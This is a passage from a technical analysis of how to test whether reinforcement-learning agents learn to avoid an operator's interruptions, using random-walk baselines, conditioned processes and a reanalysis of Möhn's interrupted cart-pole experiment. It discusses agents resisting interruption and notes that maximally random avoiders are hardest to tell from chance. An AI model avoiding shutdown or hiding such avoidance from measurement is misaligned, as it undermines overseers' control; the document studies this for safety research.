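| None | 1, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of entries into cell 3 | 0.8, 1.6, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 19% of entries into any inner cell | 0.6, 1.5, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

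The random mover favours neither left nor right under the placebo. If an agent trained with the placebo favours the left, the location of the interruptions can't be the cause. If only the agent trained with stops in cell 3 favours the left, and does so by more than the second row predicts, location is a plausible cause.

A placebo may still affect learning. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained Q-learners on a large open grid and returned them to the start with a fixed probability at each step. The learners moved at random throughout training, and the researchers periodically tested the policy learned so far with exploration and resets turned off. Moderate reset rates sped up learning by more than they sped up a random walker's search for the goal. Zhou and colleagues explain that resets cut off roundabout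 paths, so information about the reward spreads back to the start in fewer episodes. On a second map, with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it, high reset rates slowed the random walker down but still sped up learning.

After the same amount of training, an agent with the placebo may therefore be more skilled than an agent without interruptions, and may move differently for that reason alone. The fairest comparison is between two agents that are interrupted equally often, one at the boundary and the other at random times.

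The resets did not change the route that the agents finally learned on the cliff map, but this may depend on how the learner treats resets. Zhou and colleagues' agents did not update their estimates after a reset. If an interruption instead ends the episode, with no further reward, a 1% chance of interruption at each step affects the estimates in the same way as multiplying all future reward by 0.99 at each step. Huang's equations also treat interruption and discounting as equivalent. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best routes on the cliff map for several discount factors and found that heavier discounting favoured longer routes, farther from the cliff. A placebo that ended episodes often enough could therefore teach an agent to keep away from the cliff, even if it interrupted the agent no more often there than elsewhere. To avoid confusing this effect with avoidance of interruption,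 the placebo and the boundary interruption should enter the learner's updates in the same way.

### Large environments and trained agents

To use the matrix method, we need the transition probabilities, the distribution of starting states, the exact interruption rule, and a description of the state that includes everything relevant to the next move. In the off-switch gridworld, the state must include both the agent's cell and whether the agent has pressed the button, because the tile does nothing after that. The 2026 version has a 7-by-8 grid, so it needs up to 112 states, two for each cell. A computer can solve the equations for a grid of this size almost instantly.

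A random walk can't serve as the baseline for a skilled agent, but we can calculate one from a matched control. We estimate the control's transition probabilities, multiply them by the chance of not being stopped, and work out what would happen if an operator began to interrupt the control and its policy didn't change. This separates the direct effect of cutting runs short from any change in the policy, but errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the baseline, especially for states that the control rarely visits.

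For the cart, even a rough division of its position, velocity, pole angle and angular velocity into 50 intervals each gives 6.25 million states. Simulation is usually easier. We run the chosen policy many times under the real interruption rule and process the results exactly as we process the agent's data. For interruptions at random times, the program can toss a biased coin at every step or draw the whole waiting time in advance. *First-passage and correlated reset-count statistics under threshold and Poissonian resetting* (2026) does the latter with the formula

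waiting time = −ln(1 − U)/λ

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and λ is the interruption rate. With a rate of 0.01 per step and U = 0.5, the interruption comes after about 69 steps.

Simulation also gives the full distribution of a statistic, whereas the matrix formulas above give its mean and variance. If we simulate 1,000 experiments, each with as many episodes as the real one, and 30 of them lean at least as far to the left as the real one did, the p-value is about 3%. Common outcomes don't take many runs to estimate. With 10,000 simulated runs of the corridor, the estimated chance of interruption would have a standard error of 0.005. Rare outcomes need more runs. If a random mover reaches a tile in one run out of 10,000 on average, 10,000 simulated runs have a 37% chance of never reaching it, while the linear equations give the exact probability of reaching it.

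## Why uninterrupted episodes look like avoidance

In the five-cell corridor where the operator interrupts the agent on half of its visits to cell 3, a random mover leaves at cell 0 in 40% of episodes and at cell 4, beyond cell 3, in 20%. The operator interrupts the other 40%. If the experimenter logs only the completed episodes, two-thirds of the logged episodes end at cell 0 and one-third at cell 4, even though both exits are equally far from the start and the agent chose every step by tossing a fair coin.

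In the previous section, an observer could tell random returns to the start from a real pull by looking at individual moves, but that doesn't work here. Half of all episodes begin with a step to the left, and 80% of those finish without an interruption, compared with 40% of those that begin with a step to the right. So two-thirds of uninterrupted episodes began with a step to the left, and an observer who sees only those episodes will conclude that the agent tends to move away from the tile.

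On a continuous track, we can calculate the size of the lean from the average position alone. Suppose many Brownian carts start at 0 on a track with no left edge, and each one that reaches +1 stays there. The average position of all the carts remains 0, because moving carts have no drift and stopped carts don't move. After one time unit, 32% of the carts are at +1, so the other 68% must average −0.46. After four time units, 62% have stopped and the rest average −1.6. The carts still moving average left of 0 because this sample excludes those that reached +1, not because anything pushed them left.

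### The conditioned walk

To find out how survivors move, let h(x) be the chance that a walker at *x* finishes its run without an interruption. A share P(x, y) of the walkers at *x* steps to *y* without being stopped there, and a share h(y) of those goes on to survive. Dividing by the share of all walkers at *x* that survive gives the survivors' step probabilities:

P\*(x, y) = P(x, y) · h(y) / h(x)

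Mathematicians call this *Doob's h-transform*, where h is the probability of finishing uninterrupted from a given cell. In the corridor, h is 0.8 in cell 1 and 0.6 in cell 2, so a survivor in cell 2 steps left with probability ½ × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3, as above.

Camargo and Popov (2016), in *One-dimensional random interlacements*, work out the case of a coin-tosser that never reaches a boundary on an open track. The chance of surviving forever is zero, so they first condition on something possible, namely that the walker gets N steps away from the boundary before touching it. From a distance of *d* steps, the chance of this is d/N, by the gambler's ruin formula. The chance that a survivor's next step leads away from the boundary is therefore

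½ · ((d + 1)/N) / (d/N) = (d + 1)/(2d)

N cancels, so the formula still holds as N grows without limit. A survivor one step from the boundary moves away from it with probability 1. That probability falls to 0.75 at two steps, 0.6 at five and 0.505 at a hundred. We would expect much the same from an agent that disliked the boundary and reacted strongly near it but hardly at all far away.

The effect on where survivors go is large. By Camargo and Popov's formulas, a survivor that starts ten steps from the boundary has a 50% chance of ever coming within five steps of it and a 10% chance of coming within one. An ordinary coin-tosser on the same track is certain to do both.

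With a time limit, h also depends on how many steps remain. Five steps from the boundary, a coin-tosser that will survive the episode steps away with probability 0.59 if 100 steps are left and 0.54 if ten are left. With four or fewer left, the probability is exactly 0.5, because it can no longer reach the boundary in time. Survivors therefore seem to grow less cautious as the time limit approaches, and an observer might conclude that the agent knows when the episode will end.

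A survivor's average step is (d + 1)/(2d) − (d − 1)/(2d) = 1/d away from the boundary. The continuous version is Brownian motion with a drift of 1/d, and *Exact solutions for the probability density of various conditioned processes* (2024) gives the same result. This drift doesn't require a force. The distance between a fixed point and a particle moving at random in three dimensions has the same drift, only because there is more room farther out.

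*Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) points out that the drift is the same when the survivors are the walkers that leave at the far end of a finite track, wherever that end is. We can therefore use this drift for the cart's track, where the runs that escape interruption are those that end at −2.4. Our calculation assumes Brownian carts with no time limit and weights the expected time at each position by h.

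| Runs included | Share of runs | Time on the left ÷ time on the right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2.4 |
| Ended at +1 (interrupted) | 71% | 1.4 |
| Ended at −2.4 (uninterrupted) | 29% | 6.5 |

Dropping the interrupted runs nearly triples the surplus on the left. An experimenter who drops them and still uses 2.4 as the baseline will find what looks like strong evidence of avoidance, even though the cart moves at random.

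### When both ends are dangerous

Suppose the operator stops the walker when it reaches either end of a track of length L, and we measure how much time it spends in the tenth of the track nearest each end. If the ends only turned the walker back, it would spend 20% of its time in these two regions in the long run. Walkers that have not yet been stopped spend much less time there, but the percentage depends on when we observe them.

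| Walker | Density at position *x* | Share in the outer tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected at both ends | constant | 20% |
| Survivors, at the end of a long run | proportional to sin(πx/L) | 4.9% |
| Indefinite survivors, over their whole history | proportional to sin²(πx/L) | 1.3% |

The sine is the shape of the slowest-fading wave in the density between absorbing ends, and the other waves eventually become negligible. *Killing (absorption) versus survival in random motion* (Garbaczewski, 2017) shows why positions across the whole run follow a squared sine. To be at *x* in the middle of a long surviving run, a walker must reach *x* alive and then survive the rest of the run. Each requirement contributes one factor of sin(πx/L). Positions recorded at the end of the run have only the first factor, because the walker doesn't have to survive any further.

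Demographers or doctors who examine the people still alive at a given date see an end-of-run distribution, as *Quasilimiting behavior for one-dimensional diffusions with killing* (2010) notes. An experimenter with complete recordings of surviving episodes would see something closer to the last row. The runs needn't be very long for this. On a track two units wide, the survivors' density approaches its final shape with a time constant of only 0.27 time units, according to *Sweetest taboo processes* (Mazzolo, 2018).

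Mazzolo also multiplies the survivors' drift by a constant α, and finds that the walker never touches the ends if α is at least ½. The long-run density is then proportional to sin(πx/L) raised to the power 2α. With α = 2, the walker spends only 0.1% of its time in the outer tenths, so survival alone would not explain an agent that kept this far from the ends. With α = ½, it spends 4.9% of its time there, the same as survivors at the end of a run. An observer who confused survivors' end positions with their positions over the whole run would misjudge the strength of the apparent push by a factor of two.

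Mazzolo recommends these conditioned processes to physicists as a model of things that respond to a wall before they touch it, such as ions near an electrified barrier, or fish, which observers have found to keep away from walls. The paper isn't about selection effects, but the same equation describes both a fish that avoids the wall and a random walker that happened not to hit it.

### The closest process that always escapes interruption

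This coincidence has a general explanation. *Relative entropy* measures how far one random process, Q, departs from another, P. For each possible path we take the logarithm of how much more probable the path is under Q than under P, and then average over the paths that Q produces:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(path) · log( Q(path) / P(path) )

The relative entropy between two processes is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Of all the processes that always escape interruption, the random walk conditioned on escaping has the smallest relative entropy from the original random walk.

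1. Let A be the set of uninterrupted paths, and P(A) the chance that the random walk produces one of them. The conditioned walk P\* gives each path in A the probability P(path)/P(A), and gives all other paths zero.
2. Let Q be any process that produces only paths in A. On those paths P = P(A) · P\*, and putting this into the definition gives D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P\*) − log P(A).
3. The last term is the same for every Q. The term before it can't be negative, and it is zero only if Q is the conditioned walk.

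The smallest possible departure from the random walk is therefore −log P(A), where P(A) is the chance of survival. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) describes the h-transform as the smallest change that makes a process satisfy the condition. *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition* (2022) uses the relative entropy to measure how rare the selected runs are.

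In the corridor, for example, if the operator stops the agent every time it enters cell 3, an agent that moves at random completes one episode in three without interruption. The table compares this random agent with three agents that never enter cell 3, and gives relative entropy in bits per episode.

| Policy | Steps left from cell 2 | Steps left from cell 1 | Interrupted | Relative entropy from the random mover |
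|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 50% | 50% | 67% | 0 |
| Straight to the exit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2 bits |
| Left from cell 2, coin toss in cell 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 2 bits |
| Conditioned walk | 100% | 75% | 0% | 1.58 bits |

All three avoiders have to step left from cell 2, which adds one bit to their divergence from the random walk each time. A mild lean to the left in cell 1 adds only 0.19 bits, and it avoids more than that by making a return to cell 2 less likely.

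An agent could actually follow the policy in the last row, which avoids the tile completely. Its episodes have exactly the same distribution as the random mover's uninterrupted episodes. Take an uninterrupted path that returns to cell 2 *k* times before leaving. The random mover produces it with probability ¼ × (¼)ᵏ, and the avoider with probability ¾ × (¼)ᵏ. The avoider is three times as likely to produce the path whatever *k* is, so the details of the path add no evidence about which agent produced it beyond the fact that it was uninterrupted.

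Whether ten uninterrupted episodes are evidence of avoidance therefore depends on how they were chosen. If the agent ran exactly ten episodes and none was interrupted, that result is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as probable for the avoider as for the random mover, which is strong evidence. If someone picked the ten from a longer log because they were uninterrupted, the sample is equally probable for both and provides no evidence, and neither would a larger sample chosen the same way.

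### Avoiding interruption while staying as random as possible

An agent might have reason to act like a lucky random walker, because the conditioned walk is also the best policy for a kind of agent that control theorists and machine-learning researchers study for other reasons. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, considers an agent that chooses the probabilities of its next state directly and tries to minimize its total penalty. The penalty at each step is q(x), for being in state *x*, plus the relative entropy between the agent's chosen probabilities and those of the "passive dynamics", which is usually a random walk.

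In Todorov's simplest example, an agent can bias a coin that is fair under the passive dynamics. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. Leaving the coin fair has an average cost of 0.5, while making heads impossible has a relative-entropy cost of 0.69. Lowering the chance of heads to 27% minimizes the total cost, at 0.38. An agent of this kind therefore stays partly random even when it knows which outcome is better.

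For longer tasks, let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from state *x* onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of the state. The agent's best policy u\*, and the equation for z, are

u\*(y|x) = p(y|x) · z(y) / Σ p(y′|x) · z(y′)

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(y′|x) · z(y′)

where *p* is the passive dynamics and the sums run over all possible next states y′. Suppose that interruption has an infinite cost and everything else is free. Then z is 0 in the interruption region, 1 at a safe exit, and everywhere else the average of z over the next states of the random walk. The chance of survival, h, satisfies the same equations, so z = h. The best policy is then p(y|x) · h(y)/h(x), which is the conditioned walk, and its total cost from the start is −log h.

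The match also holds for agents that only mildly dislike interruption. Suppose half of the random mover's interrupted episodes are missing from the log of the corridor with the certain stop. In the remaining episodes, the interruption rate is 50% instead of 67%, and the agent steps left on 62.5% of its moves from cell 2. An agent of Todorov's kind with a penalty of ln 2 (about 0.69) for each interruption would produce the same figures with a complete log. In general, an interruption penalty of *q* has the same effect as keeping each interrupted episode with probability exp(−*q*).

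Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020) apply this connection in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*. Physicists often need examples of rare events, but simulating a system millions of times and discarding nearly all the runs is wasteful. Rose and colleagues instead train a learner to generate such paths. Its reward for each path is the logarithm of the path's weight in the selected sample, minus the logarithm of the ratio of the path's probability under the learner to its probability under the original process. They prove that maximising the average reward brings the distribution of the learner's paths as close as possible, in relative entropy, to that of the selected paths.

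In one of their tests, a coin-tosser has to return to 0 after 100 steps without ever going below it. By our calculation, a fair coin-tosser manages this about once in 640 attempts. Three learning algorithms practised the task with large but finite penalties for breaking the rules. The most successful one learned to step up every time it was at 0, to step up or down about equally at the heights it visited most, and to come down when it was in danger of ending too high. It learned this from penalties, but fair coin-tossers show the same kind of behaviour if you keep only the successful attempts. *Reinforcement learning of rare diffusive dynamics* (2021) extends the method to diffusing particles.

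Selection can also be less obvious than deleting interrupted runs. An experimenter might keep only long runs in which the agent spent an unusually small share of its time near the boundary. *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (Chetrite and Touchette, 2015) covers selection on time averages like this one. As the runs get longer, the selected ones come to resemble a process for which such a share is typical. Of all such processes, it is the one closest to the original in relative entropy. For diffusions, this process is again the best policy of a controller that is penalized in proportion to the square of the drift it adds.

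Rose and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning tends to produce a deterministic policy. A standard learner that had come to avoid the tile would probably walk straight to the exit every time, and such regular paths would soon distinguish it from a lucky random mover. Avoiders trained with *maximum-entropy* methods, which reward randomness as well as success, are the hardest to tell apart from random movers. These methods are established, so such an avoider could arise in practice.

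The equivalence also requires that the agent control everything random about its path. Rose and colleagues find the connection with maximum-entropy learning less clear when the environment is itself random. The original corridor is random because the operator stops each entry into cell 3 with probability one-half. One-third of the uninterrupted episodes end past cell 3, because by chance the operator never stopped them there. An agent can't control this by choosing its steps, so to be sure of never being interrupted, it would have to stay out of cell 3.

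### Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data

Deleting interrupted episodes can mislead the agent as well as the observer, if the agent learns from the episodes that remain. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that deleting interrupted episodes to stop an agent from learning about interruptions is likely to introduce a bias, and they refer to an example similar to the one below.

1. The agent chooses between two routes. Route B pays 1/2. Route A leads by chance to one of two places, say with equal probability, and these pay 2/3 and nothing. Route A is worth 1/3 on average, so the agent should take route B.
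2. The operator interrupts the agent whenever it enters the place that pays nothing, and the experimenter deletes the whole episode.
3. In the remaining episodes, route A has paid 2/3 every time.
4. The agent learns to take route A. It now earns less than it could, and the operator has to interrupt half of its episodes.

More training doesn't remove the error, because the deleted outcomes never appear in the data. With these numbers, the agent prefers route A once the operator interrupts more than two-thirds of its visits to the place that gives no reward.

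The agent in this example ends up seeking the route with interruptions, even though deletion makes a random mover look as if it avoids them. Whether the agent seeks or avoids that route depends on what the deleted episodes contained. If the operator had interrupted the agent in the place with a reward of 2/3, the surviving episodes would have made route A look worthless, and the agent would have had a reason to avoid it. Deleting interrupted episodes may therefore create real avoidance if it happens during training, or the appearance of avoidance if it happens before the analysis.

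### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the interrupted episodes, including the step that triggered the stop. Across all episodes, half of a coin-tosser's moves from any cell go left and half go right, whatever happens afterwards. A program can easily lose the final step, for example by checking for an interruption before it saves the new position. If it does, every recorded move from the cell next to the boundary leads away from it, even though no episode is missing. A control without interruptions needs equivalent treatment, such as cutting each run at its first crossing, which the next section applies to the cart.

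If the interrupted episodes no longer exist, we need to compare the surviving ones with a baseline selected in the same way. We can calculate h and use the conditioned walk, or simulate the null model and delete its interrupted runs too. With a matched control, we can discard the episodes in which the control crossed the boundary. Correcting the baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a cart's surviving runs spend five times as long on the left as on the right. The cart seems to avoid the stop if we compare that ratio with the baseline of 2.4 for all runs. But the baseline for surviving runs is 6.5, so the cart spent less time on the left than a random walker that also survived would have.

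A good fit to the conditioned baseline doesn't show that the agent isn't avoiding interruption, because an avoider that moves as randomly as possible would fit equally well. To tell the two apart, we need only the number of episodes the agent started, not recordings of the interrupted ones. In the corridor with the certain stop, if 30 episodes were uninterrupted, we would expect a random mover to have started 90 episodes and an avoider to have started only those 30.

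When the operator stops only some entries, and we know the probability, we can also correct the surviving episodes by weighting them. In the corridor where the operator stops half of the entries to cell 3, an episode that enters the cell once has a 50% chance of reaching the log, so it should count twice. Each further entry doubles the weight. The weighted episodes then split evenly between the two exits, as they would without interruptions. The correction becomes noisier as stops become more likely, because it relies on a few episodes with very large weights. If the operator stops every entry, no surviving episode has entered the region, so weighting cannot correct for the missing ones.

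## Testing a learner against its baseline: the cart-pole experiment

Möhn's cart-pole experiment compares interrupted learners with matched controls that weren't stopped at +1. Möhn withdrew the first claim of a large effect after two readers pointed out flaws in the method. In the corrected data, the interrupted carts still lean further left than the controls, but it is unclear from the published figures whether the interruptions caused this.

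### The experiment and its first result

The control agents trained on the standard track, and the interrupted agents trained on OffSwitchCartpole, which has the same physics but also ends the episode with a reward of 0 when the cart passes +1.

Möhn wrote both learners, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning. Each estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of 256 cosine functions of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It learns by adjusting the weights. The parameter λ, which Möhn set to 0.9 for both learners, controls how far each correction spreads back to earlier steps in the episode. Both learners choose a random action one time in ten.

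Most researchers would call each of Möhn's 200-episode rounds a *training run*, because the learner starts it with every weight at zero.

The controls don't match the interrupted agents perfectly, because OffSwitchCartpole also signals to the learner that it has been interrupted, and the interrupted learners have a second set of weights to handle the signal. The experiment doesn't test Orseau and Armstrong's proof about Q-learning, because Möhn's cart moves continuously and every crossing ends the episode.

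The first report was online by November 2016, when Möhn, under the username rmoehn, linked to it from a short script in *Q-learning for the OffSwitchCartPole-v0*. According to the abstract of *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Sarsa spent 4 to 6 times as many steps on the left when interrupted as when not, and Q-learning 2 to 3 times as many.

Both ranges contain one of the earlier Brownian ratios of left to right, which are 2.4 if the left end of the track stops the cart and 4.8 if it turns the cart back. It is tempting to conclude that the learners were simply diffusing, but the match is weak evidence for three reasons:

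- Both learners used a track whose left end stops the cart. A random walk on it gives 2.4 for both learners and can't give 4.8 for one of them.
- Möhn counted only the steps within one unit of the centre. On that count, the two Brownian ratios are 1.58 and 2.
- Möhn's figures compare interrupted carts with uninterrupted ones, while the Brownian ratios compare the left side with the right.

A fair baseline for the first claim requires applying Möhn's counting method to random walkers in both conditions, which also reveals the flaw in the method.

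### Steps after a crossing

Möhn originally counted every step between −1 and 0 as left and every step between 0 and +1 as right. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Safely Interruptible Agents*, objected that this could make an unaffected learner look affected. As rmoehn explains in a forum comment, an uninterrupted cart adds extra steps to the count when it returns from beyond +1, even if it behaved exactly like an interrupted cart until it crossed.

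We can calculate the size of this error for Brownian carts, in the same time units as before.

| Brownian cart | Time from −1 to 0 | Time from 0 to +1 | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted at +1 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| Uninterrupted, all steps counted | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1 |
| Uninterrupted, cut at the first crossing | 1.12 | 0.71 | 1.58 |

The return visits add 0.78 time units on the left and 1.19 on the right. They add more on the right because a returning cart re-enters at +1. Under the original method, interruptions would therefore appear to raise the ratio of left to right by 58%, even for a cart that cannot learn. This bias is serious but too small to explain a factor of 4 to 6.

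Patrick LaVictoire suggested the remedy in the last row, which is to cut every run at its first crossing. In an example from Möhn, an uninterrupted cart moves from 0.99 to 1.041, returns to 0.89 and later reaches 1.44. The observer counts the steps up to 0.99 and discards the rest, including those after the return to 0.89. Recordings of interrupted episodes also contain one position beyond +1 for each interruption, which Möhn removes too.

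### Why cutting at the first crossing works

For any policy that interruption does not affect, the cut paths of interrupted and uninterrupted runs have the same distribution, so the agreement between the first and last rows of the table doesn't depend on Brownian motion.

Let s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ be the situations and actions in a run up to step *n*, and suppose the cart has not crossed +1 before that step. The probability of this path is

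P(path) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀|h₀) · p(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|h₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Here μ gives the probability of each starting situation, π is the policy, hₜ is everything the agent has observed up to step *t*, and *p* describes the physics.

1. μ is the same in both conditions, because both start the cart in the same way.
2. *p* is the same until the crossing, because the stop changes nothing before the cart reaches it.
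3. π is the same by assumption, since interruption does not affect the policy.
4. All the factors are therefore equal, so the path has the same probability in both conditions. Cutting discards everything after the crossing, which is the only part that could differ.

Anything we calculate from the cut paths, such as the share of time on the left or the chance of dropping the pole before crossing, then has the same distribution. The proof allows for momentum, memory and any degree of skill. For a continuous track, it uses probability densities instead of probabilities.

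It also helps check the software. If we run one fixed policy twice with the same random seed, once with the stop and once without, the two cut paths should be identical at every step. Any difference points to a mistake in the code or a difference between the environments, such as the extra signal in OffSwitchCartpole.

Cutting leaves a surplus on the left in both conditions, so the observer should compare the two groups with each other rather than with an even split between left and right.

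The assumption in step 3 is hard to meet while an agent is still learning. An uninterrupted learner keeps learning after it crosses +1, so its policy in later episodes may differ from an interrupted learner's for reasons unrelated to avoidance, as the next section explains. The proof covers a learner only until its first crossing in training. We could extend it by also excluding the steps after each crossing from the control's learning, and by having the control treat crossings the same way the interrupted learner does. Both groups would then begin each episode with the same distribution of weights. But this control would no longer show how the agent would have learned without interruption.

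Cutting a run short is very different from deleting it. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example of deletion biasing training, and deletion biases a comparison in a similar way. Suppose an experimenter keeps all the interrupted runs of a Brownian cart but deletes every control run that crosses +1. The interrupted carts would seem to be drawn towards the stop, because their left-to-right ratio is 2.4, compared with 6.5 for the remaining controls.

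### The corrected results

For the second analysis, Möhn cut every episode at the first crossing, counted positions all the way to the left end, and used about ten times as much data. Möhn reports the mean and standard deviation of the cart's position in each condition. The last row gives the values calculated earlier for a Brownian cart, which are the same with and without the stop once we cut the runs at the first crossing.

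| | Mean, interrupted | Mean, uninterrupted | Standard deviation, interrupted | Standard deviation, uninterrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.116 | −0.056 | 0.374 | 0.450 |
| Q-learning | −0.160 | −0.074 | 0.394 | 0.485 |
| Brownian cart | −0.47 | −0.47 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In all four groups of learners, the cart's average position is left of centre, but nearly half of this shift appears without any interruption. The interrupted carts average only 0.06 units further left than their controls for Sarsa and 0.09 for Q-learning. For comparison, the cart's starting position varies over a range of 0.1 units.

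The Brownian cart leans much further left than any of the learners, but this doesn't mean that the learners were attracted to the stop. A learner has to keep correcting the cart's motion to keep the pole up for 500 steps, and the standard deviations show that the carts stayed fairly near the centre. A cart held near the centre seldom reaches +1, so cutting at +1 removes little and produces only a small lean. These learners should therefore be compared with the control's mean of −0.056 or −0.074, not with −0.47.

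Christian Kamm suggested a *linear-quadratic regulator* to Möhn as a baseline between a random walker and a trained control. Engineers calculate this kind of controller from the system's physics, trading off errors in the cart's position and the pole's angle against the force used. It balances the pole but cannot learn, so interruptions could not change it. However, it would represent only one of many good ways to balance a pole, whereas the matched controls show the range of ways the learners found.

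The spread was also smaller with interruptions, by 17% for Sarsa and 19% for Q-learning. In a note among the plots, Möhn wrote that interruptions "limit variance" and don't move the whole distribution to the left, and asked why the means and standard deviations differed by similar amounts. One possible reason is that the interrupted carts spent less time on the far right, which would lower both numbers. As a rough check, we can take a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the uninterrupted Sarsa carts and remove everything to the right of 0.63. Its mean falls to −0.116, the observed value, and its standard deviation falls to 0.40, compared with an observed 0.37. Less time near the stop could therefore explain most of the narrowing, and tighter control on both sides might explain the rest.

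The shift is larger for Q-learning, although Q-learning is in theory the safer of the two. We can't attribute the larger shift to the learning method alone, because Möhn discounted future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step for Sarsa and 0.999 for Q-learning. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value in Sarsa's estimates and 90% in Q-learning's, so an interruption lowers the Q-learner's estimated future reward more.

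### Why the training run is the unit of analysis

Möhn repeated the first experiment several times, and the report includes five sets of results. Each number in the next table is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of time on the right to time on the left. A value of −1 means twice as long on the left, and +1 means twice as long on the right. Möhn labelled only the first set, so we assume the others have the same layout.

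| Set | Sarsa, uninterrupted | Sarsa, interrupted | Difference | Q-learning, uninterrupted | Q-learning, interrupted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.75 | −2.86 | −0.11 | 0.19 | −1.58 | −1.77 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −2.05 | −2.61 | −0.17 | −1.14 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −1.82 | −2.60 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.26 | +1.51 | −1.07 | 0.70 | +1.77 |
| 5 | −1.37 | 0.29 | +1.66 | 0.68 | −0.71 | −1.39 |

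In sets 2 and 3, interruption multiplies Sarsa's ratio of time on the left to time on the right by about six, which fits the original claim. In sets 4 and 5, it divides the ratio by about three. Even without interruption, Sarsa's results range from 1.7 times as long on the right to 6.7 times as long on the left.

The differences average −0.43 for Sarsa, with a standard error of 0.94, and −0.51 for Q-learning, with a standard error of 0.63. Both averages are smaller in magnitude than their standard errors, and smaller than the −0.66 that a Brownian cart would produce under the original way of counting. It is unclear which way of counting produced each set of differences.

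Treating each time step as an independent observation would give a very different impression. In the first set, the interrupted Sarsa carts spend 87.9% of their counted steps on the left and the uninterrupted ones 87.1%. With about 170,000 steps in each group, this difference would be 6.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about one in 100 billion. The Q-learning difference in the same set would be more than 70 standard errors from zero. But in set 4 the Q-learning difference is the same size in the opposite direction, so at least one of these two apparently certain Q-learning results must be wrong.

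Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes the same mistake, called *pseudoreplication*, in simulations of computer networks. A student who records a million packets from one simulation has only "one experimental unit, observed a million times". To avoid this mistake, the experimenter identifies the unit that starts with fresh randomness and reduces all the data within each unit to a single number. In Möhn's experiment, that unit is the training run.

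*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a learning program to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to an individual animal. We can learn a lot about one rat by observing it a thousand times in a maze, but little about its subspecies. Trained agents can differ as much as individual rats do. In one test, the researchers used the same program to train 1,000 agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Most scored about −450 and some about −250, so the average of −425 described neither group well.

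Modern language models show the same problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same reward and measured how much its actions depended on the reasoning it had written. Each run showed a statistically significant effect compared with its own controls, but the estimates were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A study with only one run would have reported a positive or negative effect depending on which run it had. In *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a comparison of scoring rules for classifiers, the same average differences were statistically significant when the analysis treated 90 related pairs as independent, but not when it accounted for their dependence.

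Another problem with the sets in Möhn's first report is that their step totals must come from far fewer training runs than the report states. A full experiment of 156 training runs contains 31,200 episodes. Untrained learners last about ten steps per episode, so each condition would have over 300,000 steps near the centre even if no learner improved. The printed totals for the first set are 176,232 and 170,107 for Sarsa, and 18,374 and 167,604 for Q-learning. The total of 18,374 would mean less than one step per episode.

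The settings may also have changed between sets. A December 2016 version by Möhn used 16 training runs per condition and kept the environment's own time limit, while later versions removed that limit and added discounting and random tie-breaking. We should therefore use the five sets to show how much results can vary, not to estimate the effect of interruption precisely.

The second analysis has much more data, but Möhn published only pooled means and standard deviations. If we treated ten million positions in each condition as independent, Sarsa's shift of 0.06 units would be over 300 standard errors from zero. At the other extreme, if each learner kept its cart in one place for a whole training run, all the variation would be between runs, and the standard error would be the pooled standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Sarsa had roughly 156 interrupted runs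 and twice as many uninterrupted ones, so its shift would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero. For Q-learning, with roughly 156 runs in each condition, it would be 1.7.

The true figures lie between these extremes. If half of Sarsa's variance came from differences between training runs, its shift would be 2.1 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold for significance. The mean from each training run would be enough to determine the true figures.

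Differences between learners might also explain two things that puzzled Möhn. The histogram for Q-learning was stable for six million steps and then began to change, and the split between left and right sometimes jumped suddenly. Each training run contributed at most 100,000 steps, so six million steps came from at least 60 runs. Adding a few learners that each favour one side throughout could noticeably shift a histogram of that size.

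In a working copy of *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn remarks that doubling the number of training runs from 16 to 32 hardly reduced the standard deviation. This is expected, because the standard deviation measures how much learners differ from one another, and training more of them doesn't make them more alike. Doubling the number of runs instead reduces the standard error of their average by a factor of 1.4.

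### How to run the test again

A new experiment would need matched controls that differ from the interrupted agents only in the interruption. Both groups should have the same observations, number of weights, discount factor and time limit. Sharing random seeds between the groups can remove some of the noise. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated drone flights that share a seed and differ in whether a supervisor temporarily takes control. For learners, the benefit fades as the two agents in a pair learn from different experiences, but pairing them takes no extra effort.

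#### A mirrored boundary

Möhn interrupted the cart only on the right, so a bias to the left might come from the interruptions or from something in the program that favours the left, as the original tie-breaking rule did. A second interrupted group, stopped at −1, would separate the two explanations. Avoidance should push this group to the right, while a fault in the program should push both groups in the same direction.

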